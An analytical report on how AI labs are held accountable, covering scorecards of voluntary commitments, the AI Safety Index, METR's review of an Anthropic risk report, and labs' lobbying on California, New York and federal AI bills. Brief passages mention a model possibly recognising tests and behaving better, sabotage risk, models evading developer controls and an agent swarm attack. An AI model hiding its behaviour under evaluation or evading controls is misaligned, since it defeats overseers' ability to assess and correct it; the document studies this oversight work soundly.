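In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect unreleased models from theft, and report publicly on what their models could and could not do.

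Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. The commitments were too general to check as written, so the researchers split them into 30 yes-or-no items, each based on a passage quoted from the original text. The commitment on theft became three items about a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone who steals the weights has the model. The researchers checked three things: whether the company kept the weights in a secure environment, whether it had a programme for detecting insider threats, and whether it restricted access to staff who needed it.

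A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the item described. News reports and leaks did not count.

Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every item. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The team calls 76 percent substantial agreement, but companies earned points on about half the items, so two people awarding points at random at the same rate would have agreed about half the time. The scorers' agreement was roughly halfway between chance and perfect. The team attributes the disagreements partly to vague commitments, such as "protecting children".

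OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent, and the average was 53. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories were already acting in line with the commitments. If so, their high scores are weak evidence that the commitments changed what they did.

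The companies had their lowest average score on the commitment to protect model weights, whichever of the paper's two figures is used. The paper gives 17 percent in one place and 23 percent in another because it scores Palantir zero in the first and full marks in the second. Outsiders can trace this mistake because the researchers published all 480 scores.

Their most important finding is that only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and the other seven gave the public no means of checking them. A zero may therefore mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise without publishing evidence. Silence is easiest to justify on security, since describing a defence in detail can help a thief. But at least one company met each of the three security items with public documents, so the others could probably say more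 than they do.

The checklist can also be too generous. Companies that make no images or sound received all four points for labelling such content when it is AI-generated. A company that made only text models and did nothing else would therefore have scored 13 percent (four points out of 30), the same as Apple. Meta earned its point for protecting children because it worked with child protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The team credited any constructive step, even if the company was also doing the opposite. That made the scoring more consistent, but a high score does not show that a company did more good than harm.

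The researchers recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them, and that companies report on what they did, for example six months after signing. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists its commitments beside the actions it has taken, but do not treat the page as proof that those actions were enough.

### A panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. For the Summer 2026 edition, the fourth, the institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best, and could choose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each area, then averaged the six areas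 to get an overall grade.

| Company | Overall | Information sharing | Existential safety | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B+ | D+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | B- | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | B- | D | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | F | D- |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D- (0.88) | D | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D | F | C- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | F |
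| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D- | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | D- | F | F |

The numbers are on the American scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0. The institute's text and table differ in two places. OpenAI has a C+ in the text and a C in the table. The C fits the other grades better, since a C+ starts at 2.3 and the institute evidently rounds down. It gave Anthropic a C+ for 2.66, when a B- is worth 2.7. The institute also writes that no company did better than a C- for existential safety, but the best grade in its table is a D+.

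The existential safety grade measures how well a company has prepared to control systems that match or exceed human abilities. Reviewers looked at its strategy, its monitoring of models used inside the company, its published safety research and its support for outside researchers. They found that even the top three companies had "no explicit safety strategy" and outscored the others mainly because of their research and support for outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

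Another reviewer disputed the value of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, as a main line of defence, arguing that "detection is not prevention". A lab might discover that a model has a dangerous goal and still not know how to remove it. This is a reasonable objection to relying on interpretability alone, but a lab that detects the problem can at least decide not to release the model, so detection can still help prevent harm.

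The grades for information sharing are much higher. They cover ten indicators, including whether a company publishes a description of how its models should behave, reports serious incidents and signs international agreements. Anthropic was the only company to publish both such a description and its system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts.

### Grading what labs say about extreme risk

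One of the ten indicators, "Extreme-Risk Transparency & Engagement", covers the kind of statement that most of the earlier sections discuss. Reviewers consider whether a company and its leaders publicly recognise that AI could cause a catastrophe, and whether they raise the subject themselves, with evidence and analysis. They look at how often, how specifically and how prominently the company does this. They count blog posts, testimony, interviews and signed statements, but not technical papers or safety frameworks, because other indicators cover those.

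The institute's evidence consists of quotations and a short description of each company. It considers Anthropic's leaders among the most consistent in warning about extreme risks. For Google and xAI, it distinguishes individual leaders' statements from the company's. Meta said little until it changed its leadership in 2025, and has since emphasized catastrophe more. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, calls such warnings "distraction tactics".

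Meta's entry shows how much the indicator can depend on who works at a company. In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute quoted Meta's Yann LeCun calling existential risk "complete B.S." It dropped his statements from the new edition because he had left. His departure made Meta look more worried in its public statements, even if nobody who stayed had changed their mind.

The Chinese government told DeepSeek not to speak to the media without approval, so the silence of the company's leaders is poor evidence of what they think.

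Reviewers gave one grade for all ten indicators, so readers cannot tell how any company scored on this one. If a reviewer weighted the ten equally, each would make up a sixtieth of the overall grade. Moving from the lowest mark to the highest on this indicator would then raise a company's overall score by about 0.07. That could be enough to change a company's letter grade, since OpenAI was only 0.02 short of a C+, but it would not raise a lab from a D to a B.

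The reviewers also compared what leaders say with what their companies do. The institute concludes that "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, and that stated commitments are therefore an unreliable guide to how safely these companies work. The reviewers contrasted Google DeepMind leader Demis Hassabis's concern about AI with Google's conduct towards lawmakers, which one reviewer described as "largely uncooperative". They criticised OpenAI for shifting its positions on regulation. They found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, despite Musk's warnings.

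The finding is plausible, but it is a summary of the reviewers' comments, not a measurement. The institute describes the leaders' messages as reassuring, which hardly fits Musk. It also leaves Anthropic out, even though in its own evidence it describes Anthropic's warnings and commitments as moving in opposite directions. The grade for information sharing exceeds the grade for existential safety by 2.0 points at Anthropic, 1.7 at Google DeepMind, 1.4 at OpenAI and 1.0 at xAI. The comparison is crude, since a lab can be completely honest about lacking a plan, but it suggests that readers who admire Anthropic's openness should not assume its preparations are equally good.

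### Checking one document

METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's models in August, works on a much smaller scale. In spring 2026 it examined one section of Anthropic's first risk report, published in February. In that section, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6, and any less capable model, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies five main claims. For each, the reviewers asked whether Anthropic had presented its evidence clearly, whether its reasoning supported the claim, and whether they themselves believed it. Separating these questions is useful because a badly argued claim can still be true.

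Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests that they could no longer show what it was unable to do. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

METR found several faults with the survey. The most serious was that the lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. If every respondent had thought the chance was 30 percent, all of them would have ticked "Unlikely", and Anthropic could have truthfully reported that nobody thought the model would reach the threshold. But a 30 percent chance is far too high to support a claim of very low risk. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1 percent, or letting respondents give any figure.

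The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Staff read in the introduction that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling the danger in or out, and the key table covered abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. Five of the 16 at first gave an answer other than "Unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, but not the 11 whose answers were reassuring. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone, though it received only summaries of the conversations.

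Anthropic then reported that none of the five participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of them had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct this, and published two versions of its review, one of the report as it stood and one that assumed the correction.

METR's other main objections were to Anthropic's argument. Anthropic had tried to show that the model could not fully automate AI research, but progress might become dangerously fast long before full automation. If AI ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, research could go much faster. Anthropic had also assumed that AI would automate AI research before other dangerous fields, such as work on biological weapons. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an argument for it.

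Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. In its summary of the original review, METR (2026) says it would probably have rejected this conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's report. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests had found the model incapable of such research, and because people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field.

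METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in March on a separate Anthropic report about whether the same model might sabotage people's work. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several supporting claims weak. One problem was that the model might recognise when it was being tested and behave better than usual. Again, METR was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

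A model's record after release is good evidence about that model, but it comes too late to inform the decision to release it. It would also offer little reassurance about a more dangerous model, whose first major incident might be catastrophic. METR's agreement should therefore reassure people about Opus 4.6 but not give them much confidence in Anthropic's method for judging the next model.

METR received unpublished documents under a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic could redact sensitive information from METR's review and veto its publication. Anthropic used neither power, and METR wants to drop the veto in future. A veto can mislead the public even if a lab never requests changes, because people might see only the favourable reviews. But Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if it had never appeared.

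The review was also slow. METR began it on 6 March and published it in May, after Anthropic had announced the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

A lab can make this kind of review less useful by choosing a friendly reviewer. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review and approve the reviewer, which could reduce that danger. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not used this power for the August report.

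### Do labs score well for being safe or for being open?

A lab that took excellent precautions but published nothing about them would score close to zero under Wang and colleagues' method, which counts only what companies publish. In the institute's index, the lab might still do well on current harms, where reviewers rely largely on safety tests that outsiders can run on its models. But even with an A+ in that area, an F in the other five would bring its average down to 0.72, which is a D- and just above xAI's score.

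The low score is unfair to the imaginary lab but sensible for the public, who cannot tell that lab from a silent one that takes no precautions. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor safety work. A low score means that a lab has given us little reason to trust it, and it misleads only people who take it to mean that the lab is dangerous.

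Disclosure affects how the companies rank. Meta, which has a published safety framework and answered the survey, scores well above Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud overall, but both Chinese companies beat it on current harms, where disclosure matters less. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it did not answer the survey. Its conduct may well have justified the fall, since reviewers cited reports that its chatbot had produced sexual images of children, but nobody outside the panel can tell how much the missing answers contributed.

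METR's approach has the opposite problem, because a lab can avoid a bad review by not publishing a detailed argument for reviewers to criticise. Anthropic's survey embarrassed the company because the company had disclosed it. Anyone comparing labs should therefore count the lack of a risk report against a lab, and should not treat a critical review of a lab's report as proof that the lab is worse than competitors that published nothing.

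None of these methods works well when the lab is unaware of a problem. In August Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers it uses against chemical and biological misuse. rud.is reports that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier and had to revise its past risk rating for the worse. During those months, an outsider who read every document the company published could have given it a perfect score for openness and still been wrong about how well people were protected.

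### How much do the graders' own views matter?

The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the seven disagreed. One harsh or generous reviewer could easily change a company's letter grade. If four people grade an area and one of them changes a B to an F, the area's average falls by 0.75 and the company's overall score by about 0.13. That would not be enough to put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic.

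The institute also campaigns. It organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause and an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The ten indicators for information sharing include whether a company has endorsed that statement and whether it answered the institute's survey. To earn an A in this area, a company should also advocate "stronger safety and accountability standards". A lab that disclosed everything but believed stricter laws would do more harm than good would not meet that description.

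Some reviewers are also campaigners. Sneha Revanur founded the advocacy group Encode. Nathan Calvin, who drew up the October list of complaints about Anthropic, also works there. David Krueger initiated the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and the institute's evidence on extreme risk includes which leaders signed it. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest. They may have no financial conflicts, but they are hardly neutral about whether AI is dangerous.

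These views probably affect how low the grades are more than who comes first. With equal weights, dropping the two indicators based on the institute's own projects and the one on companies' lobbying could change an overall score by at most about 0.2, and Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38. Removing the whole area of existential safety would have a bigger effect. Anthropic's average, calculated from its published letter grades, would rise from about 2.6 to 2.8, which is a B-, but it would still be first. Somebody who thinks existential risk is a fantasy can therefore ignore the institute's claim that every lab is doing badly and still learn something from the ranking.

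The institute's evidence also contains mistakes. It cites Amodei's January essay for his 25 percent estimate, which comes from the Axios event. The institute also reports that reviewers criticised OpenAI for opposing California's SB 53, but its own evidence lists OpenAI as having taken no public stance on that law. Neither mistake would change a grade by much, but reviewers had so much evidence to absorb, on nine companies and 37 indicators, that they had little chance of checking all of it.

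### How few people do this work

The Future of Life Institute wants its index to create "reputational pressure" on companies whose commercial incentives may favour profit over safety. Seven volunteers supply the grades twice a year. Wang and colleagues' evidence ends in December 2024, before most of the events in this report.

Zach Stein-Perlman's website AI Lab Watch assessed in technical detail how leading companies were trying to avert catastrophic risks. Its last update was on 15 September 2025. His second site, which examined companies' safety claims about their models, had stopped two weeks earlier. By the following summer, the companies had released much more capable models and rewritten several of the policies he had been tracking.

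The groups that remain also depend on one another. The institute still uses AI Lab Watch's list of published safety research, though its staff had to add the later papers themselves. For safety frameworks, it uses indicators and evidence from SaferAI, a nonprofit that publishes its own ratings. If the two agree that a lab's framework is weak, their views are not entirely independent, and a mistake in SaferAI's evidence could affect both. A few new laws require outside audits, which may bring more people and money into the field. For now, much of what the public knows about labs' conduct comes from a few small organisations that the labs can ignore.

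## Do labs ask lawmakers for what they say in public?

Scorecards mostly measure what labs publish, but labs also reveal their views when they ask lawmakers for something. Lobbying aims to change the law, and it uses up money and political goodwill. It also has to be specific. A chief executive can write that governments should be able to stop dangerous models, but whoever drafts the bill must decide which official may act, what that official must prove and who has the final say, and each choice makes the power easier or harder to use.

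In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a group that backs congressional candidates who favour AI safety rules. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reports that a rival group, Leading the Future, planned to spend $125 million helping candidates who want lighter regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is among its backers. Anthropic's donation was less than a day's revenue, so it is weak evidence that the company made a sacrifice.

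The loss of goodwill probably mattered more. After David Sacks attacked Anthropic in October 2025, Amodei published a long post about how much the company agreed with the Trump administration. He mentioned his praise for Trump's executive orders and a friendly meeting with Trump in Pennsylvania, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025). He probably would not have written the post if the attack had been harmless.

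Lobbying is better evidence of what a lab wants than of why, since a lab may spend heavily on a rule that suits its business. But if a lab warns the public of a danger and then asks lawmakers for rules too weak to deal with it, the lab owes people an explanation.

### California's two bills

In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans that met certain standards, and the state could have sued them for falling short even if nobody had been harmed.

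Anthropic (2024) told the legislature in a letter on 23 July that it would not support the bill as it stood. It accepted the reasons for having a law, writing that companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks and that AI systems would probably be capable of catastrophic harm in the near future. But it wanted to replace most of the bill's enforcement with what it called deterrence.

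Under Anthropic's proposal, each company would publish a safety plan and decide for itself what to put in it. The state could punish a company for having no plan, lying about it or failing to follow it, and could step in if a catastrophe was imminent. Otherwise it would have to wait until a catastrophe happened, and a company whose poor plan had contributed to the catastrophe would be more likely to have to pay.

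Anthropic also wanted to remove the new state agency that would have overseen all this, and to extend the deadline for reporting safety incidents from 72 hours to 15 days. It argued that nobody yet knew the best ways to prevent an AI catastrophe, and that officials who had never built a frontier model might make the wrong methods compulsory. Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy was less than a year old, and the company had found many ambiguities the first time it applied the policy to a product.

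This was a reasonable worry in 2024, but deterrence works badly for the largest disasters. A company worth $20 billion that causes $500 billion of damage can pay for at most 4 percent of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives the company far too little reason to be careful. And nobody could sue if AI killed everyone.

The letter was broadly consistent with Anthropic's public views, because the company had always said the science was unsettled. But at the time Anthropic was promising to pause its own training if its safeguards fell behind, and it did not ask California to require this of anyone else, possibly because a company can correct a mistake in its own policy much faster than a legislature can correct one in a law.

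Lawmakers dropped the new agency and made several of the other changes. On 21 August Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was "not certain of this" (Campus Technology, *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation*, 2024). OpenAI opposed the bill the same week, arguing that Congress should make such rules. Newsom vetoed it in September. Amodei's letter can't have made the veto much harder, since it expressed nearly as much doubt as support.

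Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, mainly required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic (2025) endorsed it on 8 September 2025, less than a week before the legislature passed it. The company still preferred federal rules, but wrote that AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington had reached a consensus.

SB 53 was close to what Anthropic had requested the year before. Under the bill, companies write their own frameworks and usually have 15 days to report an incident. Anthropic said the bill would formalise practices that it and many other labs already followed, so it would have to change little to comply.

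*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that technology industry lobbying weakened the bill before it passed. In a later reply, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei said that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version and was "not the limiting factor". His account has some support, because when Anthropic endorsed the bill it also asked for improvements, including a power for regulators to update the rules as the technology changed.

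Anthropic's private and public positions also matched on an issue with higher political stakes. In 2025 Republicans in Congress backed a bill that included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Amodei opposed the ban in the *New York Times* on 5 June and called for federal transparency rules instead, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. Albergotti's *Anthropic has been lobbying Congress to oppose a bill* cites unnamed sources who said the company was telling members of Congress the same thing. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

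### The June framework and the October draft

In June 2026 Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework alongside Amodei's essay "Policy on the AI Exponential". Quartz (2026) quotes its call for "more serious and binding regulation of AI". The framework stated Anthropic's position and was also meant to influence Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that lawmakers were then negotiating a deal to override state AI laws in exchange for new online safety rules.

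Amodei wrote that Congress should not override state law unless it passed a federal law "at least as strong as the framework", and that even then preemption should be "surgical". This is useful to outsiders because Anthropic said in advance what it would accept in return for giving up the state laws.

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. A spokesperson told Politico that the bill "represents the proposals" in the framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

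The draft would have required independent evaluators to periodically assess frontier labs and their models. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and a lab could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the department.

To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that no other agency or official could suspend a model. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) gives the fullest account and adds that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the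 department or the evaluators, meaning the court would not have to give their expertise special weight.

| Subject | June framework | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | A qualified outside body | Evaluators who certify themselves, with no licence or set standards |
| When government can block a model | When tests show unacceptable risk | When a court agrees that large-scale harm is foreseeable and imminent |
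| Dangers that justify blocking | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that worsens these | Cyberattacks, biological weapons and a model evading its developer's controls |
| State safety laws | Stay unless the federal law is at least as strong as the framework | Federal law overrides state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |
| Other state laws | Stay, for example on child safety and consumer protection | Stay, for example on child safety and civil rights |

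Anthropic took the figures of 50 people and $1 billion from California's SB 53, where they help define which risks a company has to assess and report on. Setting them too low there would, at worst, create extra paperwork. In the draft, they are part of what the government must prove before it can stop a model, so setting them too high could leave a dangerous model in use.

The requirement that a risk be imminent could matter even more. The takeover of the internet that Amodei feared in September would easily do enough damage to qualify, but he thought it might be 6 to 12 months off, so a company's lawyers could argue that it was not imminent. Officials might also have struggled to use the power against the swarm of agents that attacked Hugging Face that summer, because it did little damage.

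According to Hashim, the draft would have overridden SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. These are the three state laws that Anthropic lists on its policy page as ones it has advocated for. Replacing good state laws with a federal one makes sense if the federal law is better, so its strength is crucial.

### What the critics objected to

Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in the House in July. That bill would also override state laws on frontier AI, so the critics were objecting to more than preemption itself. Anthropic's draft was written to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risks. The FRONTIER Act doesn't do that, and it sets standards for evaluators.

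Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that without licensing, auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks. The rule that a fee can't depend on the result would not prevent this, because a lab can pay an evaluator who fails its model and hire a different one next time.

Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that, under the draft bill, a court would have to consider how much an order blocking a model might harm the developer, its users and the public. The draft did not tell the court to consider how leaving the model available might harm the public. He thought the bill would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model.

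Hashim says Anthropic's draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some respects, including company security and the risks of automated AI research. But he calls it "remarkably rigid", because it would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what makes a model safe. A year earlier, Anthropic had said regulators should be able to update their rules. AI had become much more capable since then, which presumably made updates more necessary.

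Hashim quotes Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic is more afraid that the government will enforce rules against Anthropic than that the government will be unable to enforce rules against everyone. Anthropic had some reason to be afraid after that year's Pentagon blacklisting and export controls. A company with that experience would want a judge to review the next order.

However, a judge can review an order after it takes effect. Mowshowitz thinks the government should be able to take a dangerous model down first and argue in court later. The later review would still protect a company from lasting abuse, though a bad order could cost it weeks of sales. Under Anthropic's draft, the public would bear the risk during the court case.

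### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied a few days after the leak. He said congressional offices had wanted to see what the framework might look like as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic hoped would become law. Amodei's ideas about slowing AI development, for example, were so new that the team was still working out whether they could go into a bill.

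On preemption, Cimino wrote that federal law already overrides state law on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices. He said Anthropic had meant its own version to be narrow and would revise the wording to make it clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model.

He conceded less on blocking models. He wrote that the power to halt a model was substantial, so "it makes sense for courts to apply a meaningful standard", but that the standard should not be so high that nobody used the power. He added that the draft left the government's export controls and other national security powers in place, and he compared the procedure to the one for urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz replied that under the workplace law, officials can get a temporary court order without first notifying the company, and that a mistake with frontier AI might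 be impossible to undo.

Cimino also thought it was probably time to look again at the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. His answers amount to a partial retreat. He agreed to change the treatment of state law but did not say how he would lower the bar for blocking a model.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reports that on 7 December Amodei admitted he had not read the legislative text. He said some congressional offices had asked for wording that reflected Anthropic's approach, but the team had gone beyond its task by turning concepts into a complete document, and the document's language on preemption was too broad. He said the company's position on regulation had not changed.

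Anthropic's statements before and after the leak give this some support. In June it wanted preemption to be narrowly targeted, and in his November essay Amodei said federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to do more, so the October draft looks like the exception.

But Anthropic first responded to the leak by defending the draft. Its spokesperson called the contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". The parts that angered critics also mostly benefited Anthropic, which would be unlikely if they were random drafting errors. Policy staff who constantly worry about hostile officials might produce such a text without anyone deciding to abandon the June framework.

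Even if Amodei's account is accurate, it is not very reassuring. He has written tens of thousands of words for the public about how governments should handle AI, but he did not read the text his company gave to people who could turn it into law. He was apparently wrong about Anthropic's lobbying, and anyone who judged it by his essays would have been wrong too.

### OpenAI's change of position

In May 2023 Sam Altman proposed to a Senate committee a new agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. The next month, *Time* published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union in 2022 to weaken parts of its AI Act. The company had argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system.

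These positions are compatible, since Altman wanted licences for systems much more powerful than GPT-3. But OpenAI was asking for strict rules on models that did not yet exist and lighter rules on the one it was selling. The strict rules would not have affected it for some time, while the European rules might soon have applied to its products.

By May 2025 Altman had changed his mind about licensing. He told another Senate committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful models would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI. Two months earlier OpenAI had asked the White House for federal protection from state AI laws. Governments can reasonably worry about falling behind China, but that was also true in 2023. AI had become more capable since then, which by Altman's earlier reasoning made licensing more urgent.

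OpenAI's record on state bills in 2026 is similar. In April, *Wired* reported that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would limit developers' liability for disasters such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. A developer would be protected if it had published safety reports and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI argued that bills like this would reduce serious risks and help avoid a patchwork of state rules. Anthropic opposed the Illinois bill. In Massachusetts, as mentioned earlier, OpenAI endorsed the weaker version of a safety bill.

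These positions are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's warnings that superintelligence could be catastrophic. A company that thinks its product might kill a great many people can still oppose a badly written law. But OpenAI has opposed government approval, supported limits on liability and preferred a bill without compulsory independent tests. Anyone who accepted all three would have to rely mainly on what companies choose to do and say about themselves.

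OpenAI made most of this change in public, so it didn't mislead anyone who was paying attention. Readers who remember only the 2023 hearing may still think OpenAI wants a licensing agency. Altman and Brockman's November 2026 proposal for limits on AI's capabilities suggests that the company may be moving back towards stricter controls, but they proposed that labs agree on the limits. OpenAI's support for a law to enforce them would be better evidence of a change.

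### When can a lab ask for less than it wants?

In ordinary bargaining, a lab that wants strict rules should open high, so it makes little sense for a lab to defend a weak proposal as only an opening bid. Suppose a lab wants rules with a strictness of 70 on a scale of 100, its opponents want 20, and lawmakers settle halfway. The lab gets 45 if it asks for 70, but only 35 if it asks for 50. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about Anthropic's draft, which he calls a bad sign as a template or anchor for the debate.

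Asking for less makes more sense when lawmakers will accept or reject a proposal without bargaining over it. If they would reject anything stricter than 40, a lab that wants 70 should ask for 40, because otherwise it gets nothing. Anthropic says it was in roughly this position in 2025, when it backed transparency laws because nothing stronger seemed possible. Cimino made a related argument for the draft, writing that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law unless it also constrained regulation by the states or the federal government.

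He may be right about those members, but more had become possible by October. A stricter bill with sponsors from both parties had been before the House since July. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that the Republican Senate majority leader, John Thune, was working on a safety bill with Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Her sources considered it the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Neither bill had become law, so it is still possible that only a weaker one could. Even then, Anthropic would need to show that Congress was demanding the particular concessions in its draft. For example, it is not obvious that any member of Congress had insisted on letting evaluators certify themselves.

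Preemption also makes a modest proposal riskier, because it can rule out something better. Suppose existing state laws are worth 40 on the same scale, and there is a 30 percent chance that Congress will pass rules worth 80 next year. Waiting is worth (0.3 × 80) + (0.7 × 40) = 52 on average. A federal law worth 50 that replaces the state laws and ends the debate for years is slightly worse than waiting, even though it is stricter than what exists now. If the same law left the state laws in place and did not reduce the chance of stronger rules later, the average would be (0.3 × 80) + (0.7 × 50) = 59. These invented figures illustrate why SB 53 was a better kind of compromise than the October draft. California could strengthen SB 53 later, but almost no one except Congress could have fixed the draft's weaknesses.

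A lab can also be open about the compromise by publishing the law it wants beside the one it is asking for, and saying which lawmakers' objections explain the difference. Voters could then push for the stronger version, and anyone could check later whether the lab asked for more once the objections weakened. In June, Anthropic published the framework it wanted but kept the weaker text confidential. It also told the press that the text represented the framework, so it is hard for the company to call the difference a deliberate compromise.

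The draft may not show that Anthropic's leaders have changed their minds about state law, since Amodei has now disowned that part. But he does not appear to have disowned the bar for blocking a model. EconoTimes reports that the mistakes he admitted in December were the document's scope and its wording on preemption. He also said he would personally lobby state and federal lawmakers in the coming months, which will make it much harder for him to say that he has not read the next draft.

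## What changes when the law requires or punishes a statement?

Labs have published most of their views on risk by choice, and could leave out whatever they liked. Since January 2026, American law has required some of them to publish certain information and has penalised false statements about catastrophic risk. Honest statements can also hurt a lab in court, because people who sue it can quote them.

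### What California requires

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover, among other things, how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, which safeguards they apply, how they protect model weights from theft, and how they manage the risks of models they use only internally.

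A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new text and its reasons. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It sends risk assessments of its internal use of models to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, but these aren't made public. The company may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets or public safety, but it must describe what it cut and why.

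The legislature set no safety standard. A company must describe its approach to each subject, but even a vague approach meets that requirement. The law gets most of its force from two other provisions. California can fine a company for not following its own framework, and for making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about how it manages that risk.

The ban on misleading statements exempts those that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. Anthropic, for example, hadn't noticed the eleven-month gap in its misuse classifiers, so any dispute over its earlier risk rating would be about whether a reasonable company would have noticed sooner. If Anthropic had found the gap and kept quoting the old rating, the exception would not have applied.

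Only the state's attorney general can seek these penalties, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. At its August 2026 revenue rate, Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes. The fine won't deter a company of that size, but a public finding that it had misled people about a catastrophe might.

The duty to report on a new model did not cover most of the year's Claude models, because Anthropic trained them with fewer than 10^26 operations. Read literally, the ban on misleading statements does not cover statements about those models either, because it concerns the risks of "frontier models" as the law defines them. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

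### New York and the European Union

New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, which would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amendments that removed that ban and brought the law close to California's.

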